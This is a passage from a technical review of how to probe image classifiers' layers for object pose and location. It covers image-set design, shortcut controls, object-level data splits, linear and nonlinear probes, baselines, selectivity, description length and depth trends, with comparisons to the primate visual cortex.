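Correcting the score for symmetry doesn't fix the probe's training. The table produces the same activations at 10° and 190°, but its sine and cosine labels at those angles have opposite signs. A least-squares probe will predict their average, (0, 0), and will appear to find no pose information even if the layer encodes the table's orientation perfectly. Training the probe on sin 2θ and cos 2θ solves the problem, because these values are the same at both angles. Leaving out symmetric classes is simplest,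 but some ambiguity will remain because a mug looks much the same at every angle that hides its handle.

Pose also needs a zero point, which requires a rule for which side of each object is the front. If the car models point along one axis of their files and the plane models along another, the labels for the two classes differ by 90° when the objects are parallel. A probe fitted on cars would then miss the pose of every plane by 90°, and the network would seem to mix pose with class because of a fault in the labels. Xie and colleagues defined rotation relative to a preset orientation of each model, and they pointed out that a network then has to learn something about the object's identity to report its rotation. The experimenter should check the front of every model by eye and choose classes that have a clear one, such as cars or chairs but not round lamps.

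The choice of reference frame matters as much for location. In 3DIEBench-T, the renderer shifts each object by t and then rotates it by R about the centre of the scene, placing it at Rt. Konstantinou and colleagues scored predictions of both t and Rt on the same images. A network trained with labels for the task reached an R² of 0.67 for t and 0.99 for Rt. A frozen network trained to ignore changes of view with VICReg, a method that needs no labels, reached 0.22 for t and 0.81 for Rt. The camera sees the object at Rt, so predicting t requires working out the rotation and undoing it. A low location score can therefore come from a label that mixes location with pose.

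Perspective causes a similar problem for pose. An object that moves 15° to the side of the camera's axis without turning appears rotated by about 15° in the image. The pose label will match the visible side if the experimenter measures rotation relative to the line from the camera to the object.

### Shortcuts in the image

Under perspective, an object twice as far away appears half as wide and covers a quarter of the area. Xie and colleagues scaled all their models to the same length, which prevents a probe from using the class to guess the size but lets it estimate distance well from the area of the outline. Varying the real size of the objects makes that estimate less accurate. If size and distance each vary by a factor of two, evenly on a logarithmic scale, apparent width explains half the variance in log distance instead of nearly all of it. However, a floating object that is twice as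 large and twice as far away produces exactly the same outline, so the object itself provides no other evidence of distance. The experimenter must either add a floor or other surroundings of known scale, or accept that "distance" means apparent size.

An object's location in the frame can reveal the camera's direction. Suppose a camera circles a scene, always aimed at the centre, while the object stands one metre east of the centre. The object appears on the right when viewed from the south and on the left when viewed from the north. A probe could then distinguish north from south using a layer that encodes only the object's horizontal position. Xie and colleagues avoided this by pointing the camera at the object and then turning it by a random amount. Yeasmin and colleagues cropped every picture around the object and rescaled it, which removes most of the information about location and size.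 This suits a study of rotation alone, but it rules out any test of location.

The background can also reveal the camera's direction. If the camera moves around a fixed scene, a classifier can infer the view from a tree visible only from the south, without using the object. Rotating the object in front of a fixed camera avoids this problem, provided the experimenter chooses the background at random.

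These shortcuts are easy to measure because the renderer can supply a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. From the mask, the experimenter calculates the outline's area, the two coordinates of its centre, and the width and height of the box around it, then fits a probe for each nuisance variable to those five numbers. Probes fitted to the network's activations have to score above this baseline. The baseline may be high for pose too, since a car is more than twice as wide from the side as from the front. To check the background, the experimenter can render the same scenes without the object and its shadow and run the full test on them. The pose score should then be at chance level. Xie and colleagues also made a second version of their images in which the camera pointed straight at the object, so that location hardly varied. If a pose probe scores much lower on such a version,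 it was probably relying on location.

### Available image sets

The oldest set still in common use, smallNORB, dates from 2004 and consists of photographs of toys on a turntable.

| Image set | Objects | Images | Known variables | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallNORB | 50 toys in 5 classes | 48,600 stereo pairs | 18 turns, 9 camera heights, 6 lightings | Grey photographs, plain background |
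| 3DIEBench | 52,472 models in 55 classes | 2.6 million | Three rotation angles, light position, light and floor colour | Simple renders over a coloured floor |
| 3DIEBench-T | The same | 2.6 million | The same, plus location on three axes | The same |
| TDW-117 | 548 models in 117 classes | 1.3 million | Three rotation angles, place in view, distance | Game-engine scenes, indoors and outdoors |
| PUG: Animals | 70 animal models | 215,040 | 4 camera orientations, 3 sizes, 4 textures, 64 backgrounds | Near-photographic |
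| PUG: ImageNet | 724 models in 151 classes | 88,328 | Six kinds of variable, one at a time | Near-photographic |
| PoseBench | 125 objects | 20,250 renders and 20,042 views in photographs | Rotation, 162 rendered views per object | Renders matched with photographs |

3DIEBench-T is the closest fit for a test of class, pose and location, although the experimenter has to remove symmetric classes such as bottles and bowls. TDW-117 has more varied scenes, but so few models per class that few objects can be held out. smallNORB is balanced and reserves half its toys for testing, but neither location nor distance varies. PUG: Animals looks far more realistic than 3DIEBench, but it has only four camera orientations, which are too few for predicting an angle, and only one model of each animal. *PUG* describes a trade-off between realism and control in earlier image sets, and its own sets reduce that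 trade-off but contain fewer objects.

*SpaRRTa*, another recent benchmark (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), has near-photographic scenes in five environments, but its labels are categories of direction from one object to another, such as whether a tree is to the left of a car. Kargin and colleagues discarded every scene in which the direction fell within 15° of a boundary between two categories. This removes doubtful labels, but it also excludes a third of all directions, so the resulting accuracies apply only to clear cases.

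### A worked design

A set of 10,000 images is enough for a first test, with ten classes, 20 models of each class and 50 views of each model. The classes should have a clear front and no rotational symmetry, for example car, bus, plane, motorbike, chair, sofa, laptop, piano, pistol and camera. The 20 models should exclude near-copies, which are common in public libraries, and have their fronts aligned by hand. At the speed that *PUG* reports, about one second per image, one graphics processor can render the set in under three hours.

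Scale each model to fit inside a sphere one unit across. The camera stays still, with a field of view of 50°, and the renderer draws the following values separately for every image:

- a turn about the vertical axis, measured from the line of sight and covering the full circle
- a forward or backward tilt of up to 30°
- a place in the frame up to 15° from the camera's axis, horizontally and vertically
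- a distance of 4 to 8 units
- a light direction, and one of 40 background photographs.

Even the nearest object is only about 14° across, so it stays inside the frame at 15° from the axis, and no image has to be discarded.

All the images of an object have to go into the same set, either training or test. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) rendered 26 million faces on a grid of angles and lightings and randomly assigned 60% of the images to training, so the same face at the same angle could appear in both sets under different light. They were training a network to recognise those particular faces, so it had to see each one, but a similar split would make a probe for pose look better than it is. If 40 of a car's 50 views are in the training set, a test view is on average less than 5° from one of them, so a probe could succeed by matching the test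 view to a training view of the same car.

In this design, 13 models of each class are for fitting the probe, 3 for choosing its settings and 4 for the final test.

| Use | Objects | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the probe | 130 | 6,500 |
| Choosing its settings | 30 | 1,500 |
| Final test | 40 | 2,000 |

Garrido and colleagues similarly reserved 20% of their objects. Repeating the procedure five times with different test objects puts every object in the test set once. The backgrounds need to be split separately, say 32 for the first two groups and 8 for the test. Error bars should come from resampling whole objects, because 50 views of one chair are not independent.

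Random draws leave small accidental correlations. Among the 6,500 images for fitting, class would explain about 0.1% of the variance in the sine or cosine of the turn by chance, and the individual object would explain about 2%. The experimenter can reduce both by dividing the circle into 50 sectors of 7.2° and giving each object one random turn in every sector. Shuffling the order of the turns keeps them unrelated to distance and light.

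Before running any network, the experimenter should try to predict each nuisance variable from the class, from the other nuisance variables and from the five outline measurements. Predictions from the class and from the other nuisance variables should be close to chance. Predictions from the outline measurements will score high for position in the frame and for distance (apparent size in this design), and those scores become the baselines for the two variables. The classifier under study should also classify most of the rendered objects correctly, because otherwise its activations will be responses to images it does not recognise.

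## Reading pose and location from each layer

Once the images pass these checks, the experimenter can run them through the classifier and fit probes to its layers. For the set of 10,000 images, this takes seven steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights and switch off any random operations that it uses only in training.
2. Run every image through the network and save the activations of several layers, from early to late.
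3. Turn each layer's activations into one list of numbers per image, either by keeping every unit or by averaging over positions (pooling).
4. Reduce all layers to the same number of dimensions.
5. On the 6,500 fitting images, fit a ridge regression for each continuous property, such as orientation, and a logistic regression for each categorical one, such as class.
6. Use the 30 validation objects to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
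7. Score each probe on the 40 test objects, which played no part in the earlier steps.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The matrix X has one row per image and one column per dimension of the layer. Y contains the values to predict, such as the sine and cosine of the turn. The experimenter first subtracts each column's average over the fitting images, then divides the columns of X by their standard deviations so that units with large activations don't dominate. The solution is

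W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. If λ were zero, a layer with more dimensions than images could usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. A larger λ shrinks the weights, most strongly along directions in which the activations vary little.

To choose λ, the experimenter tries powers of ten from, for example, 0.01 to 1,000,000 and keeps the value with the smallest error on the validation objects. If the validation images showed the same cars as the fitting images, the search would tend to give a λ that is too small, because memorising those cars would lower the error. Every layer of every network needs its own search, because a λ tuned on the trained network would put an untrained one at a disadvantage.

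Logistic regression computes a weighted sum for each category k and converts the sums into probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Fitting makes the correct categories as probable as possible, subject to the same kind of penalty.

For continuous properties, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. For an angle, both sums run over the sine and the cosine as well as over the test images. A perfect probe scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

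Angles also need a score in degrees, because R² can be misleading. If a probe predicts exactly half the correct sine and cosine for every image, its R² is only 0.75, even though the implied angle is always right. The angular error is the smallest turn between the predicted and true orientations, and guessing gives an average error of 90° when orientations are spread evenly around the circle. *3D Pose Regression using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mahendran, Ali and Vidal, 2017) reports the median error, which can hide a common failure, mistaking front for back. If a probe is 5° off for 60% of images and 180° off for the other 40%, its median error is 5° but its mean error is 75°.

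For categorical properties, the score is accuracy compared with chance. If the experimenter divides the circle into eight equal sectors, guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

### Equalising the layers

Layers differ greatly in size. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, the first of the four main stages outputs 802,816 numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the last outputs 100,352. A probe with more inputs has more ways to predict a property, so a difference in probe results between layers may only reflect their sizes.

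Mahendran and colleagues trained small networks to predict the pose of objects in photographs from three late layers of a frozen classifier. Predictions from the layer FC6 were more accurate than those from the next layer, FC7, for 11 of 12 categories. They attributed this to invariance that the classifier builds up in its last layers. Predictions from POOL5, the layer before FC6, were slightly more accurate still, but POOL5 has 18,432 units and FC6 has 4,096, so the extra units may explain that difference.

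Multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers can reduce every layer to the same size, say 1,000 dimensions. This roughly preserves the distances between images and favours no particular property. Principal component analysis is riskier because it keeps the directions of greatest variance. If the background causes most of the variation in an early layer, the analysis will keep the background and may discard the pose. Scoring every layer at several sizes, such as 250, 500 and 1,000 dimensions, shows whether the ranking of the layers depends on the size.

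### Why location survives pooling

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, and each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. When the object moves, its pattern of activity moves across the maps, so the layer encodes location mainly by which units are active. Just before its final layer, ResNet-50 applies global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average and should remove the location.

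In practice, some location information survives because of the edges of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill in the missing pixels with zeros (zero padding). For example, a filter that copies into each position the value of the pixel to its right will move a single bright pixel in a row one place to the left. If the bright pixel was in the leftmost position, it disappears. The average over the row is then zero, whereas it is positive if the pixel started anywhere else, so the pooled value shows whether the pixel was at the left edge. After ten such layers, the pixel disappears if it started in any of the ten leftmost positions.

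*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that trained networks can exploit this effect. A network with a single 5 by 5 filter followed by global max pooling learned to classify with perfect accuracy whether a patch was in the top left or bottom right of an image. Kayhan and van Gemert also pasted photographs into these two corners of a black square and surrounded the square with progressively wider black borders. Frozen networks with random weights could distinguish the two locations when the photographs were fairly close to the edge. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could do so from farther away.

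A related experiment asked whether each part of a network's maps contains its own coordinates. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two classifiers and trained a single convolutional layer to turn their activations into a picture that brightens steadily from one side to the other, whatever the input showed. They scored the result by its rank correlation with the correct picture:

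| Input to the readout | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 0.012 |
| Photograph alone, with one pixel of padding in the readout | 0.274 |
| Photograph alone, with two pixels of padding in the readout | 0.397 |
| VGG16 | 0.742 |
| VGG16 with its padding removed | 0.381 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 |

For a white image, the scores were 0.873 for VGG16 and 0.994 for ResNet-152, so the readout did not depend on the content of the scene. The padded readouts of the photograph also show that a convolutional probe with padding can create the location information it is supposed to detect. The effect of removing VGG16's padding is harder to interpret. The network was trained with padding, so some of the drop may come from disrupting its activations in general.

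Removing padding doesn't guarantee that pooled activations contain no information about an object's location. Kayhan and van Gemert calculated that unpadded convolution is the type most open to exploiting location, because pixels near the edge are multiplied by only some of the filter's weights. An object at the edge can therefore produce a weaker pooled response than the same object in the middle, and a probe for the object's location can use that difference. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network without padding can't encode position, but that conclusion concerns a different task, reading a unit's own coordinates from its activation. This isn't possible in an unpadded network, because identical patches of an image produce identical activations.

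In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the occupied cell from its channel averages. The network was right every time, even with 49 cells, where guessing succeeds 2% of the time. Replacing the zero padding with copies or reflections of the edge pixels made no difference, so zero padding cannot be the only source of location information. Because this network was trained with location labels, the result shows only that channel averages can encode location. The paper also reports decoding location from the channel averages of a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet classes, but gives those results only as a graph.

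Vision transformers divide the image into patches and represent each patch with a list of numbers called a token. They add a code for each patch's position at the start. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied systems that pass such tokens to a language model. Shuffling all the image tokens in one system lowered its score for locating objects from 35.3% to 1.9% but raised its score for naming them from 58.1% to 62.4%. This suggests that the language model took location mainly from the order of the tokens. A probe that averages over tokens discards their order, much as global average pooling discards the position of a unit.

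### How pooling can reverse a conclusion

Suppose a convolutional layer has one channel for cars and one for planes, each with four positions across the image, and an object activates one unit. The next layer receives all eight units and computes the total for cars, the total for planes, and a third value that is 1 if the object is in the right half of the image and 0 otherwise. A linear probe for the position, numbered 1 to 4, gives the following R² values.

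| Readout of the convolutional layer | Convolutional layer | Next layer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight units | 1.0 | 0.8 | Location becomes harder to read |
| Average of each channel | 0 | 0.8 | Location becomes easier to read |

The conclusion from the averages is wrong because the next layer receives all eight units, and location can be read perfectly from them. A sensible rule is therefore to probe whatever the next layer receives. At the end of ResNet-50, that means probing both the maps before pooling and the averages after it, since both are stages of the computation.

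Pooling affects pose as well. A car facing left and its mirror image may have the same wheels, windows and lights in the opposite order, and averaging over positions loses that order unless the filters respond to direction. If the probe instead uses every unit and the object can appear anywhere, it must learn separately what the same orientation looks like at each position, and 6,500 images may be too few for that. A compromise is to average each channel within the cells of a 4 by 4 grid and report the result beside the one for the global average. If pose is readable from the grid but not from the global average, the layer encodes it through the arrangement of features.

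### What each baseline rules out

A probe's score means little until the experimenter has run the same procedure on inputs that provide a fair comparison.

| Baseline | What it means if the classifier's layer scores no better |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The procedure has found nothing |
| Raw pixels, shrunk to 64 by 64 | The property was already just as easy to read from the image |
| Outline measurements | The layer may encode only the object's apparent size, shape and place in the frame |
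| Untrained network | The architecture can explain the score, and training added nothing |
| Network trained on pose | The layer makes pose as readable as training for it would |

Shuffled labels should produce an R² near zero. A clearly positive R² points to a fault, such as choosing λ with the test images. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) turns this baseline into a score for regression by repeating the shuffle ten times and calculating 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the average shuffled error. A mean angular error of 36°, compared with 90° for shuffled labels, would give a score of 0.6.

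The outline baseline can understate how much the outline reveals about pose when the targets are the sine and cosine of the car's angle θ. A car's outline is nearly the same width whether the car faces left or right, and nearly the same width whether it faces toward or away from the camera. Width is therefore almost uncorrelated with sin θ and cos θ, and a linear probe for them will score close to zero. But width is still very useful for distinguishing side views from end views. A probe can pick up this cue if it predicts which of eight sectors the angle falls in, or if sin 2θ and cos 2θ are added to the targets.

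The untrained network must have the same architecture, pooling and number of dimensions as the trained one, and it is best to average over several sets of random weights. Many networks rescale their activations by averages recorded during training, which the experimenter has to recompute for the untrained network. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used this baseline to test whether a vision transformer trained on classes encodes the distance to each patch of an indoor photograph. At the eighth of its twelve layers, a linear probe was off by 0.88 metres on average, compared with 1.12 metres for the untrained transformer. Even the untrained transformer did better than a constant guess, which Sanghavi attributed to its position codes, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something closer than the top.

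The network trained on pose provides a ceiling on accuracy, which is needed because some images don't contain enough information to determine the pose. The ceiling differs between classes. Among the pose-trained networks that Mahendran and colleagues compared, the lowest median error was about 4° for buses and 21° for boats, so an error of 21° from a classifier's layer would be poor for a bus but match the best result for a boat. The ceiling network needs to be trained on objects outside the test set, probably many more than 130 of them, or the ceiling will be too low.

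### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter probes a classifier's penultimate layer for the object's rotation, divided into eight sectors. The accuracies below are invented.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% |
| Trained classifier, shuffled labels | 13% |
| Raw pixels | 19% |
| Outline measurements | 24% |
| Untrained network | 34% |
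| Untrained network and outline measurements | 38% |
| Trained classifier | 55% |
| Trained classifier and outline measurements | 56% |
| Network trained on pose and outline measurements | 83% |

The 55% accuracy is more than four times chance, but that comparison overstates how much training on class labels taught the network about pose, because an untrained network, together with five measurements of the outline, already reaches 38%. Training on class labels raises this to 56%, an improvement of 18 percentage points. Training on pose, which sets the ceiling, gives an improvement of 45 points, so training on class labels achieved 40% of that.

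Adding the outline measurements to every probe is better than subtracting the accuracy of an outline-only probe from that of a network-only probe. Those two probes can each reach 34% by using entirely different information, and subtraction would then suggest that one input contains nothing beyond the other. When one probe receives both inputs, any improvement over the outline measurements alone must come from something they don't provide in linear form. The experimenter should leave the weights on the five outline measurements unpenalised, so that the penalty doesn't suppress them among 1,000 other inputs.

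The improvement of 18 points also needs an error bar. Resampling the 40 test objects and recalculating the difference each time might give a range of 12 to 24 points. If the range included zero, the improvement would not be good evidence that training had made pose easier to read. If the trained network scored clearly below the untrained one, training would have made pose harder to read.

### Control tasks and selectivity

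A probe can also score well by memorising its fitting data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for probes that predict each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

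A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags but 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe was partly recognising individual words, which is easier in the first layer.

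Copying this control task directly to images would not be useful in a design with held-out objects. The image version gives every object a random label, which a probe cannot predict for objects missing from the fitting data, so its accuracy will be at chance. The split by object already prevents this form of memorisation. To measure how much a probe could memorise, the experimenter can assign a random label to each combination of object and sector, then test the probe on new images of the same objects. With 130 objects and eight sectors, the probe would have to learn 1,040 arbitrary labels. On the one-hot toy code, it would learn them as easily as the real pose, so selectivity would be zero.

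That example also supports an objection to the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests had indicated that this probe could learn little by itself. Blaming a high control score on the probe alone assumes that the representation cannot encode random labels, and the paper questions that assumption. The objection is sound because the same linear probe can learn any grouping of the four toy images from the one-hot code but not from (c, p). This makes the control task more useful for studying disentanglement, since low selectivity with a linear probe may indicate that a layer gives each combination its own code.

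Selectivity can also be high when a layer doesn't encode the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, takes high selectivity as a sign that it does. In the unbalanced set of mostly left-facing cars and right-facing planes, a probe on a layer that encodes only class gets 80% accuracy for pose and 50% for shuffled labels, a difference of 30 points. Shuffling the pose labels within each class solves this. Most cars are still labeled as facing left and most planes as facing right, so the control accuracy is also 80% and the difference disappears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same idea for language models, shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that position alone can't explain a probe's success.

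### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations for every image, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, the message can be short.

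In the version that is easier to compute, called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has n₁ labels, which cost log₂K bits each, where K is the number of categories. Both people then fit the same probe to that block, use it to predict the next one, and refit it after every block. An unexpected label takes more bits to send, so the total length is

L = n₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

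where pᵢ is the probability according to the probe fitted to the first i blocks. For the 6,500 fitting images and eight sectors, sending every label without a probe would cost 19,500 bits. The experimenter could end the blocks after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 130 objects, so that each block tests the probe on new objects. The first two objects, with 100 images, would cost 300 bits. If two layers end with the same accuracy but one reaches it after 8 objects and the other after 64, the first layer will have the shorter code.

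A second method, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe both the probe's weights and the labels. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed closely on ELMo. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which comes before the layers that use context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Of the 10 probe designs they tried on this layer, 8 were more accurate on the random tags, but all 10 gave a shorter code for the real ones.

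They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights in every layer above the word embeddings. On another part-of-speech task, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length is therefore most useful when accuracy is near its maximum, for example when probing an early layer for location. Researchers still use it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both ways of calculating it. Description length doesn't replace the other baselines, because a correlation between class and pose shortens the code just as it raises accuracy.

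### Linear or nonlinear probes

Some researchers prefer nonlinear probes because a network may encode a useful property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Hewitt and Liang found some support for this when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. A simple probe scored 89.0%, and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. However, the larger probe also scored 92.0% on the control task, so some of its advantage may come from memorisation. Limiting the number of hidden units to ten made their part-of-speech probes much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

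The argument against nonlinear probes is that a powerful enough probe can learn almost anything from a layer that preserves the image. A large nonlinear probe trained on raw pixels is just another pose-estimation network, so its success is not evidence about the classifier. The more powerful the probe, the more its score reflects how much pose and location information the layer contains rather than how accessible that information is.

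A nonlinear probe can also outperform a linear one because it covers a larger area of its input. In the experiment on coordinates, Islam and colleagues raised the correlation for VGG16 from 0.742 to 0.830 by using three convolutional layers in the readout instead of one, and suggested that a linear readout might not be enough for position. But three layers of 3 by 3 filters also cover a 7 by 7 area, and a single layer with 7 by 7 filters scored 0.828, so the larger area explains nearly all of the improvement.

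A nonlinear probe doesn't always do better. Sanghavi compared two probes for distance, a linear one with 769 parameters and one with a hidden layer and about 197,000 parameters. The best average errors were 0.88 metres for the linear probe and 0.92 metres for the larger one, which Sanghavi took as evidence that the information is mainly linear. But the larger probe could in principle have matched the linear one, so its worse result shows that it overfitted. The result doesn't rule out nonlinear information that a better-fitted probe would find.

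The linear probe has to be the main probe for disentanglement, because linear decodability is part of the definition. A small nonlinear probe, with its own untrained baseline, helps to explain a low linear score. For example, a probe with four hidden units can recover the pose from the toy code (c, q), but a linear probe can't. If only a layer's linear score falls, the network has probably changed the format of the pose information. If both scores fall to the level obtained with shuffled labels, the network has probably discarded the information, although a more powerful probe or more images might still recover some of it.

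## How pose and location information changes with depth

Researchers who fitted linear readouts to successive layers of image classifiers have reported two different patterns. In 2015, Patel and colleagues found that nuisance variables became easier to read over the earlier layers and harder over the later ones. In 2016, Hong and colleagues found that position, size and pose were easiest to read at the top hidden layer, the last one before the class scores. The two groups used different networks, training images and test images, and the last layers they tested may not be comparable. Some later experiments varied one of these conditions at a time.

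### The rise to the top hidden layer

Hong and colleagues first studied the brain, using 5,760 rendered images of 64 objects, eight in each of eight categories (animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables). Each object appeared on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. The set had three parts, in which position, size and pose varied over a narrow, medium or wide range. The researchers recorded from macaque monkeys' inferotemporal (IT) cortex and from V4, an earlier area in the recognition pathway, and fitted linear classifiers and regressions to both. For comparison, they did the same with raw pixels and a simulation of V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins.

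Every property measured, including position, was easier to read from IT than from V4. Many researchers had regarded position as a low-level feature that matters mainly in early visual areas.

They then repeated the analysis on a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. Its top hidden layer gave the best score on every task, although the network had never been trained to predict position, size or pose. They also refitted the readouts at intervals during training, and the scores for these properties rose as the network became better at classification. The scores at the start of training provide an untrained-network baseline, which Patel and colleagues lacked, so the improvement can't be due to the architecture alone.

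The pose scores may be inflated because Hong and colleagues divided their data by image rather than by object. The set had 90 images of each object, so a readout could partly succeed by matching views of the same car. A layer that distinguishes individual objects well would make this matching easier, even if it didn't represent pose the same way for all cars. Position scores are less open to this problem because a readout can locate an object without identifying it.

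### Cluttered images and plain ones

Hong and colleagues found that IT lost its advantage when the images were gratings (patches of parallel stripes) on a plain grey background. Earlier stages then gave better readouts of the patch's position and the orientation of its stripes.

Background clutter could make an object's position harder to read from an early layer than from a later one. Suppose an object appears at one of four positions across the image, and an early layer has one unit per position that outputs 1 if there is an edge there and 0 otherwise. On a plain background only the object has edges, so a linear probe can read its position, numbered 1 to 4, without error. Now suppose the background puts an edge at each of the other three positions half the time. The best linear probe then has an R² of only 0.25. If the next layer has units that respond to the object but not to background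 edges, R² returns to 1. If a further layer averages those units over the four positions, R² drops to 0.

| Background | Edge units | Object units | Average of the object units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluttered | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

With cluttered images, researchers will report that pose and location information rises with depth if they stop measuring at the object units, and that it rises and then falls if they include the average. With plain images, it does not rise.

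The example doesn't explain why IT did worse than earlier stages on gratings. The reason may be that neurons tuned to objects respond only weakly to stripes. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026) mention in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* that early experimenters struggled to get IT neurons to respond to gratings at all.

Even so, Karami and colleagues found that some information about the stripes reaches IT. They showed two macaques full-screen gratings tilted at 45° or 135° and measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. For each brain area, they trained a linear classifier to tell which of the two gratings the monkey was watching, where guessing would be right half the time.

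| Area, from early to late | Monkey R | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| V2 | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| V3 | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| V4 | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| TEO (back of IT) | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| TE (front of IT) | 59.9% | 59.4% |

All of these accuracies were significantly above chance except the one for V3 in monkey R. In three areas outside the recognition pathway, accuracy never differed reliably from chance. Orientation information therefore persists into IT, but it doesn't become easier to decode there, since accuracy barely changed between V4 and TE in one monkey and fell by 8 points in the other. Comparisons between areas are rough because the fMRI signal also depends on how neurons with similar preferences are arranged in the tissue.

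These results fit the idea that a rise towards IT requires complex images, but they don't isolate the effect of clutter. Unlike a car on a photographic background, a grating also has no parts, no hidden side and no category. The results also come from brain areas rather than network layers. The effect of background clutter on a classifier's depth curve is therefore a conjecture. It would be easy to test by rendering the same objects in the same poses with and without background photographs.

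### Which layer counts as the last

Among label-trained networks, the finding of Hong and colleagues is the exception.

| Classifier | Property | Where it was easiest to read |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network (Patel and colleagues) | Slant, tilt, location | Middle layers |
| Convolutional network (Hong and colleagues) | Position, size, pose | Top hidden layer |
| Frozen classifier (Mahendran and colleagues) | Pose in photographs | POOL5, the earliest of three late layers |
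| Vision transformer (Sanghavi) | Distance to each patch | Eighth of twelve layers |

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "the last layer" can mean several things. In ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the last convolutional block outputs 25,088 numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Global averaging reduces these to 512 averages, and a final weighted sum turns the averages into class scores. Researchers who probe the block, the averages or the scores could all say they measured the last layer.

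The scores that Mahendran and colleagues measured fell within the last few layers of a single classifier, so a study that stopped at POOL5 would have missed the decline. It is uncertain whether a similar decline occurred in the network that Hong and colleagues studied. They measured as far as the top hidden layer, so any further decline could only appear in the class scores.

### Training images in which the object moves

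The amount of nuisance variation in the training images is the best-tested of the possible causes. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to name object categories, using either TDW-117 or the version of it in which the object is always centred. They then fitted linear readouts for the object's horizontal and vertical position at several depths.

A network that sees objects in many places might learn to represent location, because it needs to take location into account to recognise them, or it might learn to ignore location, because location has no bearing on the category. Xie and colleagues found both effects at different depths. Location was easier to read from the networks that had seen it vary in the intermediate layers, but harder in the last two layers, the global average and the class scores.

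Both kinds of network average over positions at the same point, so averaging alone cannot explain the difference between them at the end. Greater variation in location during training made location easier to read in the middle of the network and harder to read at the end. Patel and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as disentangling followed by marginalisation. The new evidence is stronger than theirs because the two kinds of network differed only in how much location varied during training, and the comparison covered six randomly initialised networks of each kind.

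The effect also occurred when Xie and colleagues trained networks to predict only an object's distance, location or rotation, instead of its category. The training images showed either one category or 117. With more categories, category became easier to read from the intermediate layers, even though the networks never received category labels. However, the researchers never varied the amount of rotation in training, so the result for location may not hold for pose.

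This effect could explain part of the conflict. Patel and colleagues trained their network on rendered images in which they deliberately varied the nuisances, while ImageNet photographs tend to show the main object near the middle of the frame. If location varied less during the training of the network that Hong and colleagues used, that training would have done less to remove location information from the last layers. This explanation is untested, and standard training procedures complicate it because they crop photographs at random, which changes where the object appears in the frame.

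Hong and colleagues trained another network on images with less variation and read horizontal position from four of its layers. But they reduced variation in background and pose together, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### What averaging hides in the last block

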